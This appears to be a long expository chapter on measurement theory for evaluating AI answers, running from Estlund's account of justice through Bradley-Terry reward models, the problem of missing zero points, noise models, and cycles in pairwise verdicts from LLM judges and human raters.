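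Robeyns also discusses two welfare states, one with more poverty and the other with more unemployment. Ranking them again requires criteria and weights, because we need to know how much each problem matters. Her remaining example is the belief, common in liberal countries, that men and women already have full equality. A critic can refute this by pointing to one change that would make things fairer, but confirming it would mean knowing that no such change remained, which does require an account of what full equality includes.

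### What a ranking cannot say

The planners in that example know they can get from 55 to 95. Suppose instead that they might get stuck at 55, and that only the final result matters. The risky path is then worth 55 plus the chance of success times 40, so it beats a guaranteed 80 only if the chance is above 62.5 percent. Planners who know only the order of the four outcomes cannot calculate that threshold.

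Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, uses this problem to show how little a purely ordinal ranking can do. His example is a campaign to stop Supreme Court justices from taking lucrative gifts from people whose cases they will hear. The campaign may fail, and the campaigners could instead choose a cause that is more likely to succeed. If stopping the gifts would improve justice twice as much as the other cause, a 50 percent chance of stopping them is as good as certain success with the other cause. The table keeps the two reforms in the same order and changes only the gap between them.

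| Gain from the sure reform | Gain from the risky reform | Value of a 50 percent chance of it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 6 | the sure reform |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | neither |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | the risky reform |

Economists can learn how much more a person prefers one option to another by asking the person to choose between gambles. Estlund doubts that this method could measure how much more just one society is than another, because how just a society is doesn't depend on what anyone would choose.

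Estlund also applies the limits of each scale to claims about justice. We need an interval scale to say that slavery is much more unjust than unequal pay, or that one country is nearly as just as another. But an interval scale is not enough to say that something is unjust, gravely unjust or nearly just, because these claims refer to a line between just and unjust.

Estlund rejects the idea that "unjust" could work like "tall". The John Hancock Building in Chicago is tall because it is taller than most buildings, and no fixed height divides tall buildings from the rest. If "unjust" worked this way, the injustice of slavery would depend on how people are usually treated, but slavery would be unjust even if most people were slaves.

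### Judgements about one thing as evidence for comparisons

Estlund concedes more to Sen than most critics do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that people can choose among options if they know only how the options compare, including how much better one is than another. But people need some basis for these comparisons. It is obvious that slavery is worse than wage discrimination, but not whether denying women the vote is worse than giving defendants too little protection at trial.

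To settle hard cases, people reason from judgements they are confident about, and many of these, such as "Slavery is unjust", assess one thing without comparing it to another. A theorist who works only with comparisons has to set such judgements aside, and Estlund sees no good reason to give up so much evidence.

Suppose a doctor reads ten answers from a chatbot and marks six as safe and four as unsafe. Every safe answer is safer than every unsafe one, so these ten judgements settle the order of 24 of the 45 possible pairs. The doctor still has to compare the other 21 pairs directly.

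This is a good argument for letting judges use a dividing line, but a weaker one for giving them an ideal, since the doctor can recognise an unsafe answer without knowing the safest possible one. Estlund thinks that if judgements about injustice are useful, a systematic account of full justice should make them more useful. He may be right, but the 24 comparisons don't depend on it. Sen himself relies on a dividing line when he writes that people can agree on the "manifest injustice" of some institutions.

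### Floors, thresholds, ceilings and toggles

The line between just and unjust could be of several kinds. Estlund distinguishes four:

- A *floor* is a zero with nothing below it. A tree can have more or less height, but it cannot have less than none.
- A *threshold* is a zero with degrees on both sides. People can have more or less wealth, and they can also be more or less in debt. (This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which any pass mark is a threshold.)
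- A *ceiling* is a point of perfection with degrees only below it. Purity has one, and so does being vertical.
- A *toggle* has no degrees. Many appliances are either on or off, and a woman is either pregnant or not.

Purity best fits Aquinas's principle. Estlund says that being purer just means being nearer to perfect purity. Unlike Sanford's "whiter", "purer" implies an ideal, since a pure sample is one without impurities. But a judge need not consult the ideal each time. A chemist who finds two grams of lead in one tank of water and five grams in another of the same size can rank them by the amount of lead.

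So the example of the mountains cannot settle whether justice needs an ideal. Justice might be like height or like purity, and we have to study justice to find out which.

Even a perfectly clear ideal may not rank the things that fall short of it. Estlund's example is equality. Everyone knows what it is for three people to have equal amounts. It is also clear that 100 and 99 are more nearly equal than 100 and 50. But suppose the three people in one group have 100, 90 and 10, and those in another have 100, 20 and 10. Three simple measures give three different results for which group is more equal.

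| Measure | 100, 90, 10 | 100, 20, 10 | More equal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between richest and poorest | 90 | 90 | neither |
| Share held by the richest | 50% | 77% | 100, 90, 10 |
| Share held by the poorest | 5% | 8% | 100, 20, 10 |

Perfect equality is the ideal on all three measures, with a gap of zero and a third for everyone. But we can't tell from that ideal which measure to use for unequal distributions. Estlund cites the economist Anthony Atkinson, who held that every measure of economic inequality involves judgements about social welfare. Someone worried about the power of the rich might look at the richest person's share, and someone worried about poverty at the poorest person's. Although Estlund criticizes purely comparative theories, his example supports Sen's claim that knowing the ideal is not enough.

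### A test for the quality being judged

Anyone who designs an evaluation can use these distinctions to work out what a judge needs. Three questions identify the kind of quality:

1. Can outputs have it to different degrees? If not, it is like being on or off, and the judge should give each output a yes or a no.
2. If they can, is there a point that no output could exceed? If so, it is like purity. The ideal is worth stating, but the judge also needs to know how to weigh different shortcomings.
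3. If there is no such point, can an output have less than none of it? If so, it is like wealth, and the judge needs to know where zero is as well as which output is better. If not, it is like height, and the judge can rank outputs with the criterion alone.

*Helpfulness* is usually like wealth. An answer can help, make no difference or do harm, as the answers about sildenafil would. There is no obvious limit to how helpful an answer about planning a career change could be, so asking a judge how close it comes to perfection may not mean much. The judge can sensibly rank such answers, but the ranking won't show which ones do harm. Narrower questions can have a limit. If someone asks which year a bridge opened, the correct year may leave nothing to improve. The designer should therefore apply the test to a type of request, not to helpfulness in general.

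*Factual accuracy* is all or nothing for a single claim. Estlund notes that a statement asserting several things is false if any of them is false. But a long answer, like water with impurities, can contain more or fewer false claims, and the ideal is none. The difficulty about equality then returns. Suppose one answer gets three historical dates wrong, and another gets only the dose of a medicine wrong. The second has fewer errors, but most patients would be safer with the first. The judge needs to know whether to count errors or weigh them by the harm they could do. An answer can also avoid false claims by saying very little, as "Check with a pharmacist" does, but it may not help much.

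*Compliance with a rule* is often all or nothing. If the rule is never to state a dose, two answers that both leave out the dose comply equally. A judge who must say which complies better will have to choose at random or go by something else, such as style, so it is better to check each answer separately. With other rules, many answers can comply fully while the rest fall short by different amounts. If the limit is 100 words, answers of 60 and 90 words both comply fully, but an answer of 400 words arguably breaks the rule more badly than one of 105. The limit alone doesn't settle whether the size of a violation matters, so whoever writes the rule has to decide.

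## Turning pairwise verdicts into scores

A judge who only says which of two answers is better ranks them without saying how much better one is, so we can't use the ranking to decide whether a small risk is worth taking for a larger gain. Developers still routinely turn such verdicts into scores with gaps of different sizes, which they can do because judges disagree. If 95 nurses in 100 prefer answer A to answer D, but only 73 prefer it to answer B, A is probably further ahead of D than of B.

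### From handwriting samples to reward models

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. His first requirement was a criterion that judges could think of in terms of "more" and "less".

He then observed that a judge who compares the same two specimens several times may give different verdicts. He supposed that each specimen makes an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The verdict will often change if the two typical values are close, but rarely if they are far apart.

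The typical value is the specimen's score. Statisticians call this score *latent* because nobody can observe it directly, but an experimenter can estimate the gap between two scores from the proportion of verdicts favoring each specimen. Thurstone called the scale's starting point arbitrary and let the experimenter score any one specimen zero.

Most reward models turn pairwise verdicts into scores with a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same method for chess players in 1929. Bradley (1982) says in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest came from tests of taste and smell, where people judge more easily with only a few samples at a time. Each item has a positive number called its worth, and the chance that A beats B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. An item of worth 3 therefore beats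 an item of worth 1 three times in four.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how reward models use the same formula. The score *s* of an item is the logarithm of its worth, which gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the score difference. Equal scores give each item a 50 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73 percent chance.

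Bradley shows how to calculate the scores using a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and to version 3 in 46 of 63. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The method, *maximum likelihood*, finds the scores that would make the whole set of verdicts most probable. A computer can start with equal scores and adjust them repeatedly, and about ten rounds are usually enough.

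| Version | Comparisons won | Worth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 0.11 | −2.22 |
| 2 | 205 | 0.52 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.23 | −1.47 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.14 | −1.94 |

Version 1 won more comparisons than version 3 because tasters tried it more than twice as often, but its worth is lower. The worths imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62 percent of the time, although no taster tried that pair. This estimate is possible because tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2. Bradley calls a set of comparisons *connected* if, however the items are split into two groups, at least one item in the first group has been compared with an item in the second.

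All four scores are negative because Bradley and Terry required the worths to add up to 1, not because the tasters disliked the product. Multiplying every worth by the same number leaves every chance of winning unchanged, so they could have required a total of 100 instead, which would have made every score positive.

A reward model replaces the table of worths with a neural network, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. For each pair in the training data, developers calculate a loss:

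loss = −log P(the preferred answer beats the rejected one)

The logistic formula gives the probability, and minimising the average loss is the same as maximum likelihood. Suppose raters choose between A and B without scoring them, and 73 percent prefer A. If the network gives A and B equal scores, the average loss is 0.69. Scoring A higher by 1 reduces the loss to 0.58, but a gap of 2 raises it to 0.66. Training therefore moves the scores towards a gap of 1.

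Bradley's example used 372 comparisons. The developers of Skywork-Reward, a family of reward models, used 26 million preference pairs, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

### Why more comparisons cannot separate the two batches

Suppose raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, both when they compare the four usable answers about warfarin and when they compare the four dangerous answers about sildenafil.

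| Pair | Difference in batch one | Difference in batch two | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 − 3 = 1 | −1 − (−2) = 1 | 73% |
| A and C | 4 − 2 = 2 | −1 − (−3) = 2 | 88% |
| A and D | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1 − (−4) = 3 | 95% |

The other three pairs match as well. A developer who collected a million verdicts on each pair would know these percentages very precisely, but they are the same for the safe answers and the dangerous ones.

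The general reason takes one line of algebra. If we add any constant *c* to the score of every answer to a prompt, then

(*s*A + *c*) − (*s*B + *c*) = *s*A − *s*B

The loss depends on the scores only through such differences, so it stays the same. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so *c* can be different for every prompt, and a dataset with ten thousand prompts leaves ten thousand constants undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons and under suitable assumptions, a reward model's scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant. More data can remove the other errors but cannot determine this constant.

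In Bradley's terms, the comparisons are not connected. If tasters compare soups only with soups and cakes only with cakes, they can find the best soup and the best cake, but nobody can tell from their verdicts which of the two is better. Likewise, scores of 4 for an answer about warfarin and 3 for an answer about sildenafil don't show that the first answer is better.

Something else has to link the prompts. Raters could compare answers to different questions, rate answers on a common scale, or be allowed to reject every answer offered. The network also provides a weak link, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. This may be why the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested could partly compare answers across prompts. But the loss doesn't directly penalize errors in these comparisons.

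Some developers set a zero point by convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes *reward centering*, which subtracts the average score of the answers to a prompt to make training more stable. The average true quality is 2.5 in the first batch and -2.5 in the second, but after subtraction both batches have the scores 1.5, 0.5, -0.5 and -1.5. Zero now means "average for this prompt", so two dangerous answers about sildenafil have positive scores and two usable answers about warfarin have negative ones.

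### Where the size of a gap comes from

A single verdict that A is better than B doesn't show how much better A is. The size of the gap can be estimated only from how often other verdicts go the opposite way, so it can't be estimated when judges are unanimous.

Bradley considers a case in which tasters always prefer versions 2 and 3 to versions 1 and 4. The best-fitting worths of versions 1 and 4 would then be zero, which puts them infinitely far below the other two. He could still measure the gap between versions 2 and 3, because tasters disagreed about that pair.

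The same thing happens in a reward model. If every rater prefers A to B, a score gap of 5 gives a loss of about 0.007 and a gap of 10 gives about 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the data don't determine how large the gap should be. Its final size depends on when the developers stopped training and on any limit they put on the scores.

Gaps are also hard to measure when judges are nearly unanimous. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, calculates that 738 independent comparisons are enough to estimate a rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If the estimated win rate is 73 percent, the true rate is then probably between 68 and 78 percent, so the gap is probably between 0.75 and 1.27. If the estimate is 95 percent, the gap could be 2.2 or any larger number. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry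 Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing answers whose rewards are fairly close.

#### The noise model

Converting a win rate into a gap also requires a *noise model*, an assumption about how judges' impressions vary. Thurstone assumed that impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, while Bradley and Terry's formula uses the logistic function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each answer's score as a random quantity and shows that the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case. A simpler alternative is a straight line, in which each extra unit of quality adds the same amount to the chance of winning until that chance reaches 100 percent.

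The three noise models space the scores differently for the same verdicts. In this table, the gap that produces a 73 percent win rate counts as 1.

| Win rate | Logistic | Normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The verdicts can sometimes rule out a noise model, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, the logistic model predicts that A will beat C 88 percent of the time, the normal model 89 percent and the straight line 96 percent. Several hundred comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to tell the straight line from the logistic model, but telling the normal and logistic models apart would take thousands. Bradley reports that these two models give very similar results in practice,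 for example in a test of carbon papers for typewriters.

Thurstone expected only one shape of noise to be consistent in this way, and he hoped experiments would confirm that it was the normal curve. Until then, he treated the normal curve as part of the definition of his scale, which he called "at best an artificial construct".

A wrong noise model can make learning methods perform worse. In one set of experiments in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the simulated preferences followed a linear function, but most of the methods assumed a logistic one. Those methods learned rewards that differed from the true ones and did significantly worse. The paper's own method, which relies on which option wins rather than on a particular noise model, did about as well as before.

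#### Close answers and hidden differences

Even the right noise model can give the wrong gaps between scores if some items are harder to judge than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three handwriting specimens. Judges' opinions of B vary one and a half times as much as their opinions of A, and their opinions of C vary one and a half times as much as their opinions of B. If 71 percent prefer B to A and 71 percent prefer C to B, the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, because when opinions vary more, it takes a larger difference to produce the same percentage. Thurstone thought it safe to assume equal variation for weights that look alike but not for English compositions, and a chatbot's answers are more like compositions.

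Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies a similar idea to raters who are short of time. An even split of votes may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error most raters miss, such as a plausible but wrong dose. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap. Xing's model multiplies the true difference between the answers by a factor for attention, so votes move closer to an even split as attention falls. If attention falls by half, raters must supply about four times as many verdicts to show which answer is better.

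Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate the true difference from the attention that raters paid, or from habits such as favouring the first answer. The fitted scores can even put answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice only the difference between B and C easily. Based on one of Xing's examples, 100 comparisons of each pair might turn out like this:

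| Pair | Wins for the better answer | Wins for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 88 | 12 |

The majority is right about every pair, so taking the majority verdict on each pair would have given the right order. But when raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by total wins, so it puts B first, with 128 wins to A's 120.

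Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what training does in such cases. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a set of win rates only if they have a particular structure. If they don't, training finds the closest fit it can, and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The scores then depend partly on which comparisons the developers chose to collect. (Cycles and mixed groups of raters cause related problems, which come up when checking whether verdicts fit a single ranking.)

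### Pairing the best of several answers with a worse one

Developers often use best-of-N sampling to build training pairs, pairing the answer the judge picks with either a random one of the others or the worst. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what scores a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming the judge never makes a mistake.

The analysis begins with a simplified version in which the developer draws the rejected answer separately, instead of taking it from the same N answers. Training then ideally gives each answer a score equal to the logarithm of a ratio, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The ratio is how often the answer wins a best-of-N contest divided by how often the system generates it. These scores always preserve the judge's ranking.

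The gaps between scores depend on how many answers are drawn. Suppose a system is equally likely to generate A, B, C or D, and draws two answers at random, possibly the same one twice. A wins if either draw is A, so its chance is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The chances for B, C and D are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The learned gap between A and B is the logarithm of 7/5, or about 0.34. With four draws, the gaps are larger.

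| Gap | True difference | Learned with N = 2 | Learned with N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| C over D | 1 | 1.10 | 2.71 |

The calculation doesn't use the true differences. If A were a hundred times further ahead of B, the judge would still pick the same winners, so the learned gaps would be the same.

The judge is always right, so the disagreement in this data comes from the sampling. Sometimes the system draws C and D, C wins, and the developer then draws A as the rejected answer. The dataset then contains a pair in which C beats A, although the judge never compared them. Such pairs keep the gaps between scores finite, but they don't measure how much better A is than C.

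When developers take the rejected answer from the same N answers as the chosen one, as they usually do, the chosen answer is always the better of the two. The verdicts are then unanimous, and if the scores have no limit, training can keep widening the gaps between them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a limit, the learned gaps get closer to those of the simplified version as N grows.

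The choice of N also affects how many comparisons a developer needs. A larger N widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn, but most pairs then involve answers near the top, so the model gets less information about the rest. In a simulation with at least 8,192 pairs, N = 2 did as well as larger values or better. With real prompts and a reward model as the judge, a larger N was more accurate when there were few pairs, and smaller values matched but didn't exceed its accuracy as pairs were added. For instance, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 setup needed half as many generated answers.

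Developers can also widen the gap between two answers by generating more answers that fall between them. For safety, Pukdee and colleagues suggest adding mediocre answers, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. On a dataset of answers that people had labelled for harmlessness, accuracy rose most when they added more low-scoring answers, and fell substantially when they added more high-scoring ones. This helps a model rank harmful answers below acceptable ones, but it doesn't show where in the ranking the harmful answers begin.

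### Learning from differences when ratings are available

Developers sometimes convert numerical ratings into pairs before training. This seems to discard information, and experiments have given mixed results about whether it helps. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed two ways of using the same ratings when each prompt has several rated answers. In *value regression*, the model learns to predict each rating, and in *value difference regression*, it learns to predict the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Both minimise the squared error.

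The analysis assumes that a rating has three parts: a value that the model can learn, an amount that depends only on the prompt, and random noise. The second part could come from a rater's mood. Suppose a generous rater gives two answers 9 and 7, and a strict rater gives an equally good pair of answers to another prompt 5 and 3. A model that cannot tell which rater marked which prompt cannot predict all four ratings, and trying to may distort its scores. But the difference between the two ratings is 2 for both prompts, because subtracting one from the other cancels out the rater's mood.

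Lee and colleagues prove upper limits on the error of learning from ratings and of learning from differences. When the developer chooses from a finite set of possible models, only the limit for ratings includes a term for prompt-level disturbances, which more data doesn't remove. They also construct a case in which learning from ratings fails, while learning from differences becomes almost certain to pick the best answer as the number of prompts grows.

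Taking differences can also make the estimates less precise, which statisticians call higher variance. Suppose, in a simple case based on one of theirs, that one answer in a hundred has a citation. The developer knows that a cited answer is worth exactly twice as much as an uncited one, but doesn't know either value. Every rating helps to estimate both values, because one is twice the other. But the difference between two ratings helps only if the pair contains one answer of each kind, as about 2 percent of pairs do. In all other pairs, the ratings differ only by noise.

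So neither method is always better. Lee and colleagues simulated 200 prompts with eight rated answers each. With no prompt-level disturbance, learning from ratings did better in every run where both kinds of answer could appear. When only 2 percent of answers were of the rarer kind, learning from ratings did better while the disturbance was small, but learning from differences did better once it grew large enough.

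The team also tested both methods on a thousand real prompts, with answers from a small language model and ratings from three existing reward models. They measured *regret*, the quality lost by choosing with the learned scores instead of picking the best answer. With 64 or more rated answers per training prompt, differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, the reductions were 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 percent. Because the ratings came from reward models, the experiment shows how well each method reproduces a reward model's choices, which may differ from people's.

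Regret also measures only the choice among answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure the harm from losing the part of a rating that depends on the prompt. That part can be useful. In the two batches of medical answers, it is the five-point difference between usable and dangerous advice. Taking differences removes those five points along with the effect of a rater's bad mood.

None of these methods requires an ideal. Thurstone's judges had to know they were comparing handwriting for excellence, and Bradley's tasters needed samples to compare, but nobody had to describe perfect handwriting or a perfect recipe. With enough disagreement and a sound noise model, an evaluator can use such verdicts to estimate both the order of the items and the relative size of the gaps between them. But the resulting scale has no fixed zero, so the evaluator can't use it to determine whether the best available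 answer to the patient asking about sildenafil is safe to follow.

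## Checking whether the verdicts fit a single ranking

Turning verdicts into scores assumes that the verdicts fit a single ranking, but they may not. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a *cycle*. A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to such verdicts will still get a score for every answer. Because scores are always transitive, they won't reveal the cycle, so the developer has to check the verdicts separately.

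### How consistent raters can produce a cycle

Each of Boot's three parties ranked the three societies consistently, but their majority votes formed a cycle. The French philosopher Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and it can also arise when three raters rank three answers.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

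Answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. It then predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair, but they actually split two to one. Adding a thousand raters with the same mix of opinions would not change the scores, which are the same as they would be if nobody could tell the three answers apart.

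A single judge can produce the same cycle by weighing several criteria. Suppose the answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for brevity. A judge who prefers whichever answer is ahead on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if no pair is tied, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when the majority verdicts contain no cycle. They also show that checking for cycles of three is enough. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Then either C beats A, and A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, and A, C and D form one.

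### Three ways to test the verdicts

The simplest test is to count the cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula by Kendall and Smith that needs only the number of comparisons each answer won. In a group of three answers without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 groups, so for *n* answers

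number of cycles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 over all answers

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. Their wins are 2, 2, 2 and 0. Four answers make four groups of three, and three of those have a clear winner, which leaves one cycle. A judge who flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25 percent of groups on average, so that is the rate to compare a real judge with.

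A bad judge can pass this test. One that always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that a method could shuffle the answers at random and report verdicts that match the shuffled order. It would produce no cycles but give a different ranking each time. They tested three small language models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen, which usually had the most, gave the most repeatable rankings.

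A stricter test is to hold back some pairs and see whether the fitted scores predict them. In the example based on Xing's work, where hurried raters overlooked some differences between answers, A beat B 60 percent of the time, B beat C 88 percent, and A beat C 60 percent. These verdicts contain no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the first two results that A will beat C 92 percent of the time, far above the actual 60 percent.

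The prediction of 92 percent depends on the logistic noise model, so a mismatch could be due to that model rather than to the single ranking. A weaker requirement applies to any model that gives each answer one score and treats the noise in every comparison alike. Under any such model, A should beat C at least 88 percent of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this weaker requirement on language models' own choices, including choices about moral dilemmas, and found significant violations for every language model and dataset it tested.

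Leaderboards that compare every system with a single baseline allow another test. If the verdicts fit a single ranking, changing the baseline should not change the order much. In Condorcet's example, the order does change. With A as the baseline, C wins two-thirds of its comparisons and B wins a third, so C ranks above B. With B as the baseline, C ranks below B, because two of the three raters prefer B to C.

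### How often language-model judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran both the cycle test and the baseline test. They used AlpacaEval, a set of instructions ranging from information searches to coding problems, with answers from 20 models. Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared the answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results from the two orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on three models were non-transitive for 4 percent of instructions when the models differed widely in ability, and for 8.5 percent when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23 percent regardless of the gap in ability, which is little better than flipping coins.

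When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, the cycles disappeared, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. They used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model took many more comparisons and slightly raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964.

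A ranking can change with the baseline even if the judge's preferences contain no cycles. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tested 22 models as baselines, and the strongest, OpenAI's o3, produced the ranking that agreed least with the one from a full tournament. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't show which of the losing models is better. So a ranking that changes with the baseline needs investigating, but the judge's preferences may still be transitive.

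Newer studies report very different rates of inconsistency, largely because they treat ties differently. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes true cycles from cases in which a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Most of the violations it reports involved ties. As with the three sticks that looked equal, these violations may show only that the judge cannot detect small differences. Wang and colleagues reduced violations from 15.2 to 4.4 percent with one judge, Llama-3.1-70B, by using the probability it gave each verdict instead of only the verdict.

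Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found no true cycles when six judges ranked two sets of school texts. They counted a pair as a tie if the judge changed its verdict when the texts swapped places. Under this rule, up to 29 percent of groups of three contained a contradiction, nearly always two ties and one preference. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, kept only the groups in which the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7 percent of these contained a cycle. But in the worst case only 117 of 800 groups qualified, so in most groups the judge had no stable preference on at least one pair.

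A low average rate of cycles can also hide problems with particular prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of groups of three summaries formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. The share of documents makes the problem look worse than it is, because eight summaries make 56 groups and one cycle among them is enough for a document to count. The failure was real for one document, where one judge's verdicts formed cycles in 30 percent of the groups.

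These judges were older or smaller models, but stronger ones are also inconsistent when answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model. Human annotators were inconsistent too, on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

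How much contradictions matter depends on what the developer wants from the judge. Brocai and Becker argue that contradictions between close items do little harm to a ranking, since almost any order of near-equals is nearly right. One small judge, Gemma-3-4B, changed its verdict on 78 percent of pairs in one set of texts, but its ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its verdict on 22 percent. Across their twelve tests, consistency on pairs that were far apart predicted accuracy well, while the rate of contradictions was not a statistically significant predictor, though twelve tests are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Contradictions between close items may matter more in best-of-N sampling, where many comparisons are close because all the answers come from one system, and answers that look alike to the judge may still differ in important details, such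 as the dose they recommend.

### Whether human preferences contain cycles

Majority verdicts can contain cycles even when each judge has a consistent ranking, so more careful judging would not always remove them. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people rank *n* answers independently and at random, the chance that the majority verdicts contain no cycle shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. This remains true if some answers are better than others and so tend to rank higher, as long as the advantage of the best over the worst stays within a fixed limit.

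They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. But the theorem requires only one cycle among all the answers, and one can be nearly certain to exist even if most groups of three answers have none. When three raters rank three answers at random, their rankings produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent. Real raters also agree more than random ones do. Most would rank every usable answer about warfarin above every dangerous one, so no cycle could include answers from both groups. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect fit is unlikely when there are many answers, but not that the best available scores would often be wrong.

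### When some raters care much more than others

Verdicts can pass every test for cycles and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is short, and answer B adds a warning about blood thinners. Seventy percent of raters don't take blood thinners and prefer A by 2 units. The other 30 percent do take them and prefer B by 10 units. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses A 88 percent of the time and the second almost never does. A therefore wins about 62 percent of all comparisons (0.7 × 0.88).

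But averaged over all raters, B is better by 1.6 units (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6), while a reward model trained on the verdicts would put A ahead by about 0.5. People who prefer B by 4 units already choose it nearly every time, so the minority's stronger preference hardly changes the verdicts.

| How strongly the 30 percent prefer B | A's win rate | Better answer on average |
|---|---|---|
| by 4 units | 62% | A, by 0.2 |
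| by 10 units | 62% | B, by 1.6 |
| by 100 units | 62% | B, by 28.6 |

With only two answers, no cycle is possible, and a single pair of scores fits the 62 percent exactly. The calculation also assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, and we can't establish that from the verdicts either.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much a developer can lose in this way. In their model, each person gives every option a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between pairs by the Bradley-Terry formula. A number β determines how closely choices follow values. With β = 5, someone who gives one option 1 and another 0 chooses the first 99.3 percent of the time. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value the method achieves, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

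They prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each person gives only one verdict and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

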